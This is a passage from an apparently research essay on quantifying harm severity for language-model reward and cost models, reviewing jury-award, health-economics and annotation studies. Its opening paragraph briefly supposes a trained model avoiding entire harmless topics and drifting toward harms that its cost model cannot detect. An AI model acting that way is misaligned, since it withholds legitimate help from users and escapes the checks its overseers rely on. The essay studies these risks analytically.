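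Suppose, then, that a developer obtains penalties in true units and leaves them uncapped. If a penalty is mistakenly large, training steers the model away from that answer, whereas if the reward model overrates an answer, training repeatedly reinforces the mistake. The damage from an excessive penalty is therefore limited to lost helpfulness, but the model may come to avoid a whole harmless topic, and the developer has few chances to notice because the model rarely produces such answers again. A harm that the cost model misses altogether gets no penalty, with or without a cap, and heavy penalties on detectable harms increase the pressure towards undetected ones.

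False alarms can also outweigh real harms. Suppose policy A causes 30 moderate harms, as before, and policy C causes 300. Suppose also that A explains chemical safety in more detail than C, and that once in 10,000 conversations the cost model misclassifies such an explanation as help with a weapon.

| | Policy A | Policy C |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate harms | 30 | 300 |
| False alarms for extreme harm | 1 | 0 |
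| True severity | 300 | 3,000 |
| Measured severity, uncapped | 10,300 | 3,000 |
| Points on the 1 to 5 scale | 64 | 600 |

Here only the bounded scale picks the right policy, A. The uncapped penalty would favour A only if false alarms occurred less than once in about 37,000 conversations. Dai and colleagues' combined cost model, trained on all three rounds of their data, misclassified about one in seven answers as safe or unsafe. Most of those mistakes probably involved borderline answers rather than answers wrongly judged catastrophic, but an uncapped penalty needs a much lower error rate at the extreme than anyone has shown for such a model.

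## Why open-ended numbers are noisy

An uncapped penalty needs a number for how bad each harm is. Annotators could choose that number on a scale with no upper limit, as American juries do when they set punitive damages, which a defendant pays as punishment in addition to compensating the victim. Those awards are notoriously hard to predict, and much of that unpredictability comes from the open-ended scale.

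### Three ways to judge the same lawsuits

Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein (1998), in *Shared Outrage and Erratic Awards*, asked whether jurors disagree about the wrongdoing or only about the dollar amount. They recruited 899 people from the voter rolls of Travis County, Texas, to read short descriptions of lawsuits in which an injured customer had sued a company. They made 28 versions of ten basic cases by changing the size of the company and, in four of the cases, how badly the customer was hurt. Participants were to assume that the customer had already won $200,000 in compensation.

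Each participant judged ten cases on one scale. One group rated how outrageous the company's behaviour was, from 0 to 6. Another rated how severely the company should be punished, also from 0 to 6. A third named an amount in dollars, with no upper limit.

Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade (1997), in *Assessing Punitive Damages*, explain how they simulated juries from these answers. For each case they drew 12 answers at random and took the median as the verdict. They then drew new juries for the same 28 cases and checked how closely the two sets of verdicts matched. The table adds the figures for individuals from Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade (1999), in *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?*

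| Scale | Variation in individual answers explained by the case | Correlation between sets of 12-person juries | Correlation between sets of 30-person juries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outrage, 0 to 6 | 29% | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Punishment, 0 to 6 | 49% | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| Dollars, no limit | 6% | 0.42 | 0.80 |

The case someone read explains about half of the variation in punishment ratings and almost none of the variation in dollar amounts. In the case with the highest awards, about 95% of the simulated juries gave between $500,000 and $15 million, a thirtyfold range.

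Exxon paid for the study. The company was then appealing $5 billion in punitive damages for the Exxon Valdez oil spill, so it stood to gain from evidence that juries set such awards erratically. Sunstein and his co-authors disclose the funding and say that Exxon bears no responsibility for their conclusions. The gap between the scales is what one would expect from laboratory work on open-ended numbers, so the funding is more a reason for caution about their proposed reforms than about these figures.

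Unlike simulated jurors, real jurors talk to each other. In *Deliberating About Dollars*, Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman (2000) later had more than 500 mock juries deliberate. The juries' dollar verdicts were systematically higher than the median of their members' initial proposals. Sunstein reports in *The outrage heuristic* (2024) that in 27% of cases the verdict equalled or exceeded the highest of those proposals. One jury whose members had proposed between $200,000 and $10 million settled on $15 million. Asking annotators to discuss a harm until they agree on a number could therefore inflate the number.

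### Scaling without a modulus

Jurors aren't told how severe a punishment $1 million represents, so each juror has to invent a unit. In magnitude estimation, this is called scaling without a modulus. One juror might award $100,000 against one company and $300,000 against another, while a different juror might award $10 million and $30 million in the same cases. Both think the second company deserves three times the punishment, but their awards differ a hundredfold in each case.

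Taking logarithms turns that hundredfold difference into a constant added to each of the second juror's awards. Replacing each juror's awards with their ranks, from lowest to highest, removes the unit altogether.

Converting the awards to logarithms or ranks recovers most of the agreement. The case explains 42% of the variation in the logarithms and 51% of the variation in the ranks, compared with 58% for ranked punishment ratings. The people who named dollar amounts therefore judged the cases much as everybody else did. Real juries also seem to judge cases alike, since Theodore Eisenberg and colleagues found that the facts of a case predict the logarithm of the award fairly well. Sunstein and his co-authors accept that finding but object that the parties "live in a world of dollars, not of log dollars". A developer who wants penalties in proportion to severity has the same problem, because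 a modest error in a logarithm can mean a tenfold error in the penalty.

The personal units may not be entirely arbitrary. Someone who gives high awards in every case might want harsher punishment. Kahneman and colleagues looked for signs of this and found no significant correlation between the size of people's awards and either their demographic background or the importance they attached to factors such as malice. But they say they lack the data to tell how much of the variation is arbitrary.

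A jury sets only one award, so nobody can work out what unit it used. But an annotator may score hundreds of answers, and if other annotators score some of the same answers, a developer can estimate each person's unit and divide it out. The weak agreement between juries on dollar awards therefore overstates the noise to expect in open-ended feedback, at least the part that comes from differences in units.

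### Whether the bounded scales reflected the harm

The bounded scales would be of little use for measuring severity if their ratings agreed only because they did not reflect how badly people were hurt. The four cases with a milder and a more serious injury test this. The company behaved the same way in both versions of each case, and only the injury differed.

The outrage ratings didn't change when the injuries were more serious, but the average dollar award rose 61%, from $727,599 to $1,171,251. People can find conduct outrageous without knowing what came of it, so an outrage scale measures disapproval and can miss severity completely.

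The punishment ratings also rose, although they had the same six-point limit as the outrage ratings. Each of the four cases had a version with a large company and one with a medium-sized company, which gives eight pairs to compare. The simulated juries' average rating was higher for the worse injury in all eight, by 0.3 points on average, and the median dollar award was higher in seven. So the bounded punishment scale did reflect harm, and the wording of the question mattered more than whether the scale had an upper limit.

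The small increase could be a sign of compression. In the most heavily punished case against a large company, the worse injury raised the rating only from 4.93 to 5.14 but doubled the median award from $1 million to $2 million. But when the company was medium-sized, the award for the same two injuries rose only from $750,000 to $900,000, so the doubling may be partly noise.

The study also could not show how people rate cases at the top of a bounded scale, because every lawsuit concerned one injured customer and no case averaged more than 5.14 out of 6. The agreement it found on the bounded scales was about moderately different injuries.

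### Converting ratings to dollars

Sunstein and his co-authors propose that jurors rate how severely to punish the defendant and that the court convert the rating into dollars with a formula fitted to the answers of a large sample. They tested a power function,

$$\text{award} = aP^b,$$

where $P$ is the jury's punishment rating. They estimated $a$ and $b$ separately for medium-sized and large companies, because people demanded about twice as much from large companies without rating them more harshly.

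They treated the median of all the amounts people had named for a case as the community's view, and checked how close each kind of jury came to it. The converted ratings came closer than the dollar juries in 25 of the 28 cases. In the typical case, the dollar juries' error was 2.18 times as large. The test somewhat overstates the formula's accuracy, because it uses the same cases they had fitted it to. But even without conversion, punishment juries matched the community's ordering of awards better than dollar juries did, with a correlation of 0.77 against 0.69.

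The formula limits awards for extreme harms because the ratings stop at 6. Among the cases against large companies, one with an average rating of 2.38 had a median award of $200,000, and one with an average of 5.14 had a median award of $2 million. A power curve through those two points has an exponent of about 3 and converts a rating of 6 to about $3.2 million. A jury that used this curve could never award more than that, no matter how many people the company had killed.

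### Averaging open-ended numbers

How a developer combines people's numbers matters far more on an open scale than on a bounded one. On a scale from 1 to 5, one careless annotator among four can shift the average by at most one point. On an open scale, the same annotator can reverse the result. Suppose three annotators think that help with a weapon is 100 times as bad as lethal medical advice, but the fourth thinks the medical advice is worse and uses much larger numbers. The average can then rank the medical advice as worse.

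| | Lethal advice | Help with a weapon | Weapon relative to advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator | 1 | 100 | 100 times |
| Second annotator | 5 | 500 | 100 times |
| Third annotator | 10 | 1,000 | 100 times |
| Fourth annotator | 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 0.1 times |
| Arithmetic mean | 250,004 | 25,400 | 0.1 times |
| Geometric mean | 84 | 1,495 | 18 times |

The fourth annotator's answer almost entirely determines the arithmetic mean. The geometric mean, which averages the logarithms, gives everyone's ratio equal weight. Ranks would show a three-to-one majority for the weapon being worse, but not how much worse.

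A shared reference case, or modulus, also helps. If the instructions fix the lethal advice at 10, the first three annotators give the weapon 1,000 and the fourth gives it 1. The arithmetic mean is then about 750, or 75 times the score for the advice. But a modulus only standardises the unit. If the fourth annotator had called the weapon a million times as bad as the advice, the mean would be about 2.5 million, so a developer would still need to average the logarithms or use the median to limit the effect of one extreme answer.

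There is some evidence that reference cases reduce noise in monetary awards. When Michael Saks and colleagues told mock jurors what others had received for similar injuries, such as the average award or a few examples, the jurors' awards for pain and suffering varied much less.

People's answers also move towards the reference, an effect called anchoring. In one experiment, people first said whether they would pay a certain amount to save 50,000 seabirds a year from oil spills, and then named the most they would pay. The average was $20 when the first question mentioned $5, and $143 when it mentioned $400. An arbitrary reference can therefore make answers agree without making them much better. Sunstein (2025), in *Noisy Law*, expects noise and anchoring wherever officials put a price on things like environmental harm without a modulus.

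A reference case from one category may not carry over to another. *Predictably Incoherent Judgments* (Sunstein, Kahneman and colleagues, 2001) argues that people judge a case mainly against others of the same kind. In one experiment, 114 people set punitive damages for a business fraud, for a child's serious injury, or for both. The table shows the median awards.

| | Child's injury | Business fraud |
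|---|---|---|
| Judged alone | $2 million | $5 million |
| Judged together | $2.5 million | $0.5 million |

People judged the fraud to be serious when they compared it with other frauds, but minor when they compared it with an injury to a child. Their bounded ratings of outrage and punishment shifted in similar ways, so a bounded scale doesn't prevent this effect. If annotators scored insults against a reference insult and weapons against a reference weapon, the two sets of scores would be in different units.

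### Open-ended scores for chatbot answers

Researchers have tried replacing short rating scales with magnitude estimation when evaluating chatbots. *Towards Best Experiment Design for Evaluating Dialogue System Output* (Santhanam and Shaikh, 2019) compared four methods, with 40 crowdworkers for each. The workers judged replies in 50 Reddit conversations for readability and for coherence, meaning how well a reply fitted the conversation. The replies came from three small models far weaker than today's chatbots, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

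One group rated replies on a Likert scale from 1 to 6. Two groups gave each reply a number from 0 to 999 in proportion to the score of a human-written reply. That score was always 100 for one group and was calculated by a formula for the other. The last group ranked the three models' replies from best to worst. In the table, 1 is perfect agreement.

| Method | Readability | Coherence |
|---|---|---|
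| Likert scale, 1 to 6 | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| Magnitude estimation, reference fixed at 100 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Magnitude estimation, reference calculated | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Best–worst ranking | 0.75 | 0.80 |

Open-ended numbers can be more reliable than a short scale when workers share a reference and the scores undergo a logarithmic transformation, which Santhanam and Shaikh applied before comparing them. Much of the Likert scale's disadvantage comes from some workers being stricter than others. On a measure that ignores constant differences between workers, the Likert scale scored 0.75 for readability and 0.83 for coherence, about the same as the calculated reference.

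These figures fall when the analysis includes fewer workers, which suggests that they describe the average of all 40 workers' ratings. If so, the standard formula for the reliability of averages gives a single worker's readability ratings a reliability of about 0.07 on the Likert scale and 0.32 with the reference fixed at 100. Preference datasets usually have only a few annotators per answer, so even the better method would leave much noise.

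High agreement can also come from everyone staying close to 100. Workers who used the fixed reference gave similar scores for readability and coherence (a correlation of 0.79, compared with 0.1 on the Likert scale), so they may not have been judging two separate qualities.

*Studying the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Evaluation of Conversational Agents* (Santhanam, Karduni and Shaikh, 2020) tested this by removing the reference for some workers. All 77 workers used magnitude estimation, in groups of 18 to 22. Some answered both questions on one screen and others on separate screens.

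| Layout and quality judged | Agreement without a reference | Agreement with a reference |
|---|---|---|
| One screen, readability | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| One screen, coherence | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| Separate screens, readability | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Separate screens, coherence | 0.15 | 0.73 |

The reference improved agreement in three of the four comparisons. The largest improvement was for coherence rated on its own screen, where workers without a reference hardly agreed. The reference also raised the average score from 59 to 73 in one layout and from 61 to 69 in the other, closer to the reference value of 100. Workers with a reference saw both a human-written reply and its score, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of a shared example from the influence of the score.

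Neither experiment involved harm, and the limit of 999 kept scores below ten times the reference. The results support using a shared reference case, but they don't show that annotators could reliably score a harm a thousand times as bad as the reference.

### Scope insensitivity

An open scale lets people report that a million deaths are far worse than a thousand, but only if they perceive the difference. People often barely respond to such differences in scale, a pattern called scope insensitivity.

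In the best-known demonstration, from 1992, William Desvousges and colleagues told people that migrating birds drown each year in uncovered oil ponds, which the birds mistake for water. Each group read a different number of deaths and was asked how much they would pay for nets to cover the ponds.

| Birds that die each year | Average payment offered |
|---|---|
| 2,000 | $80 |
| 20,000 | $78 |
| 200,000 | $88 |

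When the number of bird deaths was a hundred times higher, people said they would pay only 10% more. Kahneman and his colleagues suggest that people picture a single exhausted bird, its feathers soaked in oil, and answer based on how they feel about that image, which hardly changes with the number of birds.

The effect also occurs with human deaths. In a laboratory study by Jonathan Baron and Joshua Greene, a tenfold change in the number of lives saved made no difference to what people would pay. In a study of chlorinated drinking water, a 600-fold difference in the risk of death produced a fourfold difference in payments. If payments followed a power law, a million deaths would count as about 4.5 times as bad as a thousand based on the water study, and about 1.15 times as bad based on the bird experiment.

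Payments are an imperfect measure of severity, since people could believe that 200,000 dead birds are a hundred times as bad as 2,000 and still not offer a hundred times the money. Defenders of such surveys also blame limited incomes or poor technique. Income can't explain much when the sums are this small, but technique does matter. Each person in the bird experiment saw only one number and had nothing to compare it with, much like an annotator who rates one answer at a time.

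People pay more attention to numbers when they judge several cases that differ in size. Kahneman and Ritov told people that a species' population had declined, and varied the species and the percentage lost. A larger decline raised people's ratings of importance and how much they would contribute, but by about the same amount for popular and unpopular species. People seemed to add points for the size of the loss when they should have multiplied by it. Annotators who score harms with different death tolls side by side may therefore score a million deaths higher than a thousand, but by a few points rather than a thousandfold.

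## Ways of asking that could preserve extreme severity

Economists, health researchers and computer scientists have developed other kinds of questions that might record extreme severity better than ratings or open-ended scores, and some can be answered without a score.

### Four tests for a design

To preserve extreme severity, a method can't have a ceiling below the worst case that annotators will see. Its unit has to mean the same to every annotator, or a developer can't combine answers from people who judged different cases. The answers must be consistent enough to use. The method must also be affordable and limit the distress it causes annotators, who may spend hours reading about poisonings and attacks.

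Severity estimates can pass the noise test despite large errors. In the earlier example where policy B caused a single extreme harm, an estimate of that harm's severity could be almost fifty times too low and still lead to the right choice. An estimate that is far too high can be worse, because it magnifies false alarms.

The labelled magnitude scale used for pain leaves more room at the top than an ordinary scale but still stops at 100. Magnitude estimation with a modulus has no upper limit, but people don't always take the modulus literally, and the numbers they give rise slowly as deaths increase.

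### Willingness to pay

Whitfill and Slocum hired five people, a mix of undergraduates and freelancers, to judge over 25,000 pairs of answers. The pairs came from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. Annotators put the better answer on top and typed the most they would happily pay to get it instead of the other one, though they never actually paid. For part of the dataset, annotators instead valued each improvement relative to a reference improvement worth 1, which amounts to magnitude estimation with a modulus.

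A reward model can then learn from the payments by minimising a squared error,

$$L = \sum \big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) - v\big)^2,$$

where $v$ is the payment for getting the better answer $y_w$ instead of the worse answer $y_l$. The loss is lowest when the reward gap equals the payment, so an improvement worth $2,000 gets a gap a thousand times as wide as one worth $2. The Bradley–Terry loss has no such target when the better answer always wins.

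Squaring the error also makes training concentrate on large payments. A 1% error in predicting a $10,000 payment adds 10,000 to the loss, while predicting $0 for a $1 payment adds only 1. This helps if the large payment is right, but one answer with an extra zero typed by mistake could outweigh thousands of careful answers.

Whitfill and Slocum tested the payments on pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, so that annotators could judge which model they preferred overall. Training on payments picked the preferred model in 90.3% of 401 cases, compared with 83.3% for training on plain choices. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, payments led to the preferred model 91.7% of the time and choices 33.3%, with ties counted as correct for both. The researchers had piloted several versions of this experiment and expanded the one that looked promising, so the results may somewhat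 overstate the advantage of payments.

They also trained a full 7-billion-parameter chatbot on the real payments. It ranked the preferred answer first about as often as a chatbot trained on choices (51.6% against 51.1%). When each comparison was weighted by its payment, the figures were 56.7% and 52.8%, so the payments shifted training towards the improvements that annotators valued most. The chatbot trained on payments did worse on matters of style, as one would expect if style matters less.

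Those percentages depend heavily on how strongly training penalises drift from the starting model. With a weaker penalty, the payment-weighted figures were 75.6% and 47.2%. With a stronger one, they were 28.2% and 22.8%, well below what guessing would give. Payments did better at every setting, but the size of the advantage is very uncertain.

None of this tests extreme harms. In the paper's example of a high-value case, a user asks about common data structures, and the worse answer is just a spreadsheet error message. Annotators valued the better answer at 6.34. In the low-value case, worth 0.13, both answers accurately explain the term "nuclear family". The tails of the payment distribution fall off even faster than the Bradley–Terry model implies. If some answers in the data did a thousand times more harm than most, and annotators had priced them accordingly, a few payments should be far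 larger than the rest. Perhaps the data contained no such answers, or annotators didn't price them that way.

Payments have no formal maximum, but people's incomes limit what they can offer. Whitfill and Slocum prove that training on unlimited payments always selects the model a developer prefers, assuming a dollar is worth the same to someone however much they have already spent. That assumption is reasonable for a few dollars, but it fails for someone who would give everything they own to prevent one death and so could offer no more to prevent 3,000.

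A fixed budget puts an explicit ceiling on how much annotators can spend to avoid any harm. A diagram in the paper shows annotators dividing a set amount among all the prompts, though the conclusion lists this design as future work. An annotator who has $100 and spends $50 on avoiding one death has at most $50 left to spend on avoiding 3,000 deaths. Someone who saw every case in advance could divide the money better, but if the smallest payment is one cent, no harm can be rated 10,000 times as bad as another.

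A dollar means less to a rich annotator than to a poor one, so Whitfill and Slocum propose dividing each annotator's payments by their standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the payments are. This works badly when extreme cases are rare. Suppose two annotators each value 1,000 ordinary improvements, with a standard deviation of about $1. One of them also sees a single case of help with a weapon and values avoiding it at $10,000. That one payment raises the annotator's standard deviation to about $316. After the division, avoiding the weapon case counts for about 32, and the same annotator's $1 improvements count for 0.003 each, while the other annotator's $1 improvements still count for about 1. Avoiding the weapon case is therefore worth only about 32 of the other annotator's ordinary improvements, because of which cases each annotator happened to see.

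Annotators reported that naming a payment added only about 6–10% to the time per comparison. The method is fairly noisy, as annotators agreed about 67% of the time on a small set of shared cases. *Willingness to pay for health gains*, which concerns an early warning system for disease outbreaks, lists anchoring, weak sensitivity to scale and protest answers among the known problems with willingness-to-pay questions. Annotators might understandably refuse to put a price on a mass killing as a protest.

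### The standard gamble

Health economists often measure how bad an illness is with the standard gamble, which asks how large a risk of death someone would accept to escape it. Robinson, Breckons and colleagues (2025), in *A standard gamble study to determine health state utilities associated with seizures*, put such questions to 302 people in the UK. Participants chose between living for ten years with seizures from a brain tumour and taking a gamble that gave ten years of perfect health with probability $p$ and otherwise a painless death within a week.

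If someone finds the two options equally good when $p$ is 0.9, the illness has a utility of 0.9 on a scale where perfect health is 1 and death is 0. That person would accept up to a 10% risk of death to escape the illness, so death counts as ten times as bad as the illness.

The same reasoning applies to harms from a language model. Suppose that a person must choose between a certain harm of severity $h$ and a risk $q$ of a worse harm of severity $H$, with no harm otherwise. If the person finds them equally bad,

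$$h = qH, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{H}{h} = \frac{1}{q}.$$

Suppose the lesser harm is medical advice that kills one person, and the worse harm is an attack that kills 3,000. Someone who would accept at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of the attack to avoid the one certain death treats the attack as 1,000 times as bad. Someone who gave every death equal weight would accept at most a 1 in 3,000 chance.

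The ratio $1/q$ has no upper limit in principle, but the way researchers ask can impose one. Robinson and colleagues presented gambles in which the risk of death fell from 100% to zero in steps of 10 percentage points. A person who refuses even a 10% risk considers death more than ten times as bad as the illness, but researchers can't tell from that answer whether the ratio is 11 or 11,000.

Robinson and colleagues also used a chained version, which could extend the range. It is awkward to ask people to risk death to avoid a seizure that is over in a day. So participants first compared a serious intermediate condition with death, and then compared the seizure with the intermediate condition. If the intermediate condition has utility $H_A$, the seizure's utility is

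$$H_Q = p + (1-p)H_A, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad 1 - H_Q = (1-p)(1-H_A).$$

The equivalent form shows that the ratios between losses multiply. A developer could link an insult to an injury, the injury to a death, and the death to a massacre. If at each step a person would accept at most a 10% risk of the worse harm to avoid the lesser one, the massacre would count as 1,000 times as bad as the insult, and nobody would have to consider a 1 in 1,000 chance. Errors also multiply, so if each step overstates the ratio by a factor of two, the chain overstates it by a factor of eight.

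Probabilities give everyone the same unit, but people's answers vary widely. The most severe type of seizure had an average utility of 0.522 and a standard deviation of 0.383, where the largest possible standard deviation on a scale from 0 to 1 is about 0.5. The averages still fell as the seizures became more severe or more frequent. Only 3% of participants reported not understanding the task, though 56% found it at least a little difficult.

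A more serious problem is that people tend to overweight small probabilities. If someone feels a 1 in 1,000 chance as though it were 1 in 100, then in the example they consider the attack only 100 times as bad as the single death, and the formula overstates the ratio tenfold. The formula can also understate the ratio, because a person who rounds a 1 in 100,000 risk down to zero will accept it however bad the attack would be.

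People also dislike losses more than they like equal gains. Lipman, Brouwer and Attema (2019), in *QALYs without bias?*, correct the standard gamble for both tendencies with the formula

$$U = \frac{w^+(p)}{w^+(p) + \lambda\, w^-(1-p)},$$

where $w^+$ and $w^-$ convert stated probabilities into the weights that people give them, and $\lambda$ is how much more heavily losses count. Suppose that someone weighs probabilities correctly but counts losses double. An answer of $p = 0.9$ then gives a utility of 0.82, not 0.9, and death comes out 5.5 times as bad as the illness instead of ten times.

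Lipman and colleagues estimated the weights from computer sessions of about 55 minutes with 99 students. The correction removed the significant differences between the standard gamble and another common method, in which people give up years of life for better health. That is encouraging, but the students valued fairly mild conditions, and their four choices about each condition could locate a probability only to within about 6 percentage points, so we can't assume the correction would work at a probability of 1 in 1,000.

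### The person trade-off

The person trade-off replaces probabilities with numbers of people. In *Trading people versus trading time*, Damschroder, Roberts and colleagues (2005) asked how many cures of moderate leg pain would do as much good as curing 100 people of severe shortness of breath. The median answer was 650, which makes the breathlessness 6.5 times as bad as the leg pain.

People could answer with any number, and many of the answers were too large to use. At least a quarter of the 20 people who faced this question held that every possible patient with breathlessness should come before anyone with leg pain. One of them would cure the hundred people with breathlessness and "let the six billion deal with it". A single infinite answer makes the mean infinite, so only the median is usable. An infinite answer also implies that no number of moderate harms could outweigh one severe harm,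 which few people would believe about every pair of harms. Two other people refused to choose between the groups, and the researchers had to treat each refusal as a ratio of one. Since some people wouldn't trade leg pain against breathlessness, asking how many insults equal one death is unlikely to work better.

The answers also reflect ideas about fairness. When another group chose between saving people with paraplegia and saving people in perfect health, 91% valued the two equally. Yet most of the same people had been willing to give up years of life to avoid paraplegia. Their answers were consistent because they thought paraplegia makes a life harder but no less worth saving. A developer therefore couldn't learn from the trade-off how bad paraplegia is.

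Some participants found the task upsetting. One called the questions "disgusting" and compared them to asking which child a parent loves more. Another feared that choosing the group without paraplegia would make her a bad person. Damschroder and colleagues interviewed each person once, face to face, but annotators might have to answer hundreds of such questions alone.

Haagsma, Maertens de Noordhout and colleagues (2015) used a simpler version in a much larger study, *Assessing disability weights based on the responses of 30,660 people*. They surveyed people in four European countries online. Some questions described two health programmes and asked which had done more good. One had saved 1,000 people from a rapidly fatal illness, and the other had saved between 1,500 and 10,000 people from a lifelong but non-fatal condition.

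As the number in the second programme rose from 1,500 to 10,000, the share of people who picked it rose by only 12 to 19 percentage points, depending on education. The severity of the non-fatal condition also made little difference. Haagsma and colleagues concluded that the answers contained too much error to set a scale. *A systematic literature review of disability weights measurement studies* found the same problem in two studies of the general public and judged such questions too complex for studies of that kind.

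Haagsma and colleagues also asked respondents which of two people was healthier. These answers were far more consistent, and each country's estimates correlated at 0.94 or higher with the pooled estimates for all four countries. So the public can rank harms quite reliably, even when it can't say how many times worse one is than another.

### Choosing the worst of four

Best–worst scaling gets more out of such comparisons by showing four items at once. If annotators pick the most and least harmful of four answers, a developer learns the result of five of the six possible pairs. The usual score for an answer is

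$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{times chosen as most harmful} - \text{times chosen as least harmful}}{\text{times shown}}.$$

*Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* (Kiritchenko and Mohammad, 2017) compared best–worst scaling with a nine-point rating scale. Crowdworkers judged how positive or negative 3,207 words and phrases were. The researchers split the annotations in half and measured how closely the rankings from the two halves matched. With the full data, the correlation was 0.98 for best–worst scaling and 0.95 for ratings, and best–worst scaling needed only 30% as many annotations to reach 0.95. The gap was much wider for difficult phrases, such as positive ones that contain a negation, where the correlations were 0.79 and 0.17.

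Hada, Sudhir and colleagues (*Ruddit*, 2021) used the method to have 725 crowdworkers judge the offensiveness of 6,000 Reddit comments. Scores from two halves of the annotations had a correlation of 0.88. They point out that people who have read many highly offensive comments may stop noticing moderate ones. Comparisons guard against this, because someone who finds two comments harmless can still tell which is worse. This would help annotators who see harmful material all day.

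But the scores run from −1 to 1, so best–worst scaling has a ceiling. Hada and colleagues showed each comment in eight different sets of four, alongside 24 other comments in all. Suppose that a developer does the same with answers from a language model, that deadly medical advice is worse than anything except help with a mass killing, and that one answer in 1,000 gives such help. The chance that the advice never meets one of those answers is

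$$0.999^{24} \approx 0.98.$$

In that case annotators choose it as the most harmful every time, and it scores 1, the same as the mass killing. A more complex statistical model doesn't solve this. Kiritchenko and Mohammad note that such models usually give results similar to simple counting, and a logistic model has no finite estimate for an item that is always chosen.

A hybrid method lets people compare items and give numbers at the same time. In *Efficient Online Scalar Annotation with Bounded Support*, Sakaguchi and Van Durme (2018) showed annotators five political statements at once and had them rate each from very conservative (0) to very liberal (100). Scores based only on the order of the statements settled into a narrow range. The table shows two examples, alongside benchmark scores from earlier ratings by other people.

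| Statement | Benchmark | Order only | Order and numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the republicans are useless" | 100 | 75.8 | 91.9 |
| "democrats are corrupt" | 0 | 29.9 | 7.4 |

Using numbers restored most of the range that the comparisons had lost, and the hybrid method needed about a third fewer annotations than separate ratings. Sakaguchi and Van Durme regard fixed end points as essential to their scale. Political opinion may have such end points, but the severity of harm has no obvious upper limit.

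People can also use cards to show the size of the gaps in a ranking. *Bayesian Deck-of-cards-based Ordinal Regression with Sequential Preference Elicitation* (2026) develops a method in which people rank several levels and put more cards between two levels the further apart they seem. A statistical model estimates how much strength each number of cards represents, so ten cards need not mean ten times as much as one. This suits people who can feel that one gap is bigger than another without knowing the ratio. But a limited deck, like a bounded rating scale, would cap how large a gap they could report.

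### Comparing with reference cases

Comparisons lack a scale, but reference cases of known size could supply one. Suppose a developer writes seven cases in which a model's answer causes 1, 10, 100 and so on up to a million deaths. An annotator first decides whether a new answer is worse than the case with 1,000 deaths, then compares it with a more or less severe case depending on the result. Three comparisons are enough to place the answer between two neighbouring cases. If it falls between 1,000 and 10,000 deaths, the developer can record a severity of about 3,000 deaths.

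When annotators compare an answer with reference cases that have known death tolls, they only have to recognise that a million deaths are worse than a thousand, which nearly everyone can do. They don't have to decide how much worse, because the ratio can be calculated from the death tolls. All annotators also use the same unit, one death. An answer worse than the most severe reference case would reach a ceiling, but the developer could add a more severe case.

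The remaining uncertainty is about a factor of ten, which is too small to change the result of the earlier policy example. A careless answer to the first comparison would cause a larger error, because the annotator would then be working in the wrong half of the range. The developer would therefore need to repeat some of the questions.

*Estimation of Disability Weights in the General Population of South Korea* shows that fixed reference points can work in health research. It derived weights for 256 conditions from paired comparisons alone by including states such as full health among the options. But those weights lie between full health and death, so the study provides no evidence about comparisons with mass casualties.

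Harms that don't involve deaths are harder to place. An annotator may have no settled view on whether a fraud that ruins 50,000 people is worse than ten deaths. Two annotators could reasonably place the same harm several steps apart because their values differ, and more comparisons won't remove that disagreement.

### Inferring strength from how people choose

Kaufmann and colleagues' ResponseRank method needs only ordinary choices from annotators. It infers the strength of a preference from a signal such as response time, on the assumption that people choose faster when the difference between the options is large. Because some people are quicker than others, the method compares response times only within a group, such as one annotator's choices. It also uses only the order of those times, so a choice that took an hour because of a lunch break has no more effect than any other slow choice.

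Suppose that an annotator makes two choices, and let $s_1$ be the reward gap for the faster one and $s_2$ the gap for the slower one. Training tries to maximise

$$P = \frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1} + e^{s_2} + 1} \cdot \frac{e^{s_2}}{e^{s_2} + 1}.$$

The left-hand fraction rewards the model for making $s_1$ larger than $s_2$. The 1 in each denominator stands for an imaginary comparison with a gap of zero. This keeps both gaps positive, so the chosen answer gets the higher reward. With a single choice, the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry model.

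In simulations with artificial response times, ResponseRank matched the accuracy of ordinary training while using 61–83% as much data. Kaufmann and colleagues then tried it on MultiPref, a dataset of real preferences between chatbot answers in which four people judged each pair. The table shows how different signals affected accuracy on RewardBench 2.

| Signal of strength | Result compared with ordinary training |
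|---|---|
| Agreement among the four annotators | 3.0 points higher |
| Annotators' own label, "slight" or "clear" | 0.6 points higher, not statistically significant |
| Response time | poor |

Response time may have failed because the annotators also had to answer other questions about each pair, which made the timing less precise. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest trying datasets with simpler tasks.

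A deeper problem for extreme harms is that response time measures how easy a difference is to see, not how severe the harm is. Many of the worst answers are dangerous partly because the danger is hard to see. An annotator can spot a misspelled first word in two seconds, but might need a minute to find a lethal dose in the fourth paragraph of a polite answer and another minute to check it. ResponseRank would then push the reward gap for the spelling error above the gap for the lethal dose.

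Agreement has the same weakness, since four people may all notice the spelling error while only one notices the dose. It also can't go higher than unanimity. Since the method uses only the order of the signals, $P$ keeps rising as $s_1$ grows, so training has no target for how large the strongest preference should be.

### Describing consequences and weighing them separately

All these methods require annotators to judge both what an answer would cause and how bad that would be. A developer could split the work. Annotators would record the likely consequences, such as the number of deaths, the number of people affected and whether the damage is reversible. Experts or a public process would decide openly how much each consequence counts. The severity of an answer is then

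$$\text{severity} = \sum_k w_k n_k,$$

where $n_k$ is the number of people who suffer consequence $k$ and $w_k$ is its weight. If a death has a weight of 1 and a permanent injury 0.3, an attack that kills 3,000 people and permanently injures 10,000 has a severity of 6,000. Deadly medical advice to one user has a severity of 1.

Public health already measures severity per person and counts people separately. The Global Burden of Disease study, which compares the damage from diseases worldwide, adds the years of life lost to early death to the years lived with a disability, after multiplying the disability years by a weight between 0 (full health) and 1 (death). In Haagsma and colleagues' European version, the weights run from 0.004 for mild anaemia or slightly blurred distance vision to 0.677 for severe multiple sclerosis. The weights are bounded, but the total is not, because it grows with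 the number of people affected. A bounded scale therefore causes few problems when it describes what happens to one person and a separate count records how many people it happens to.

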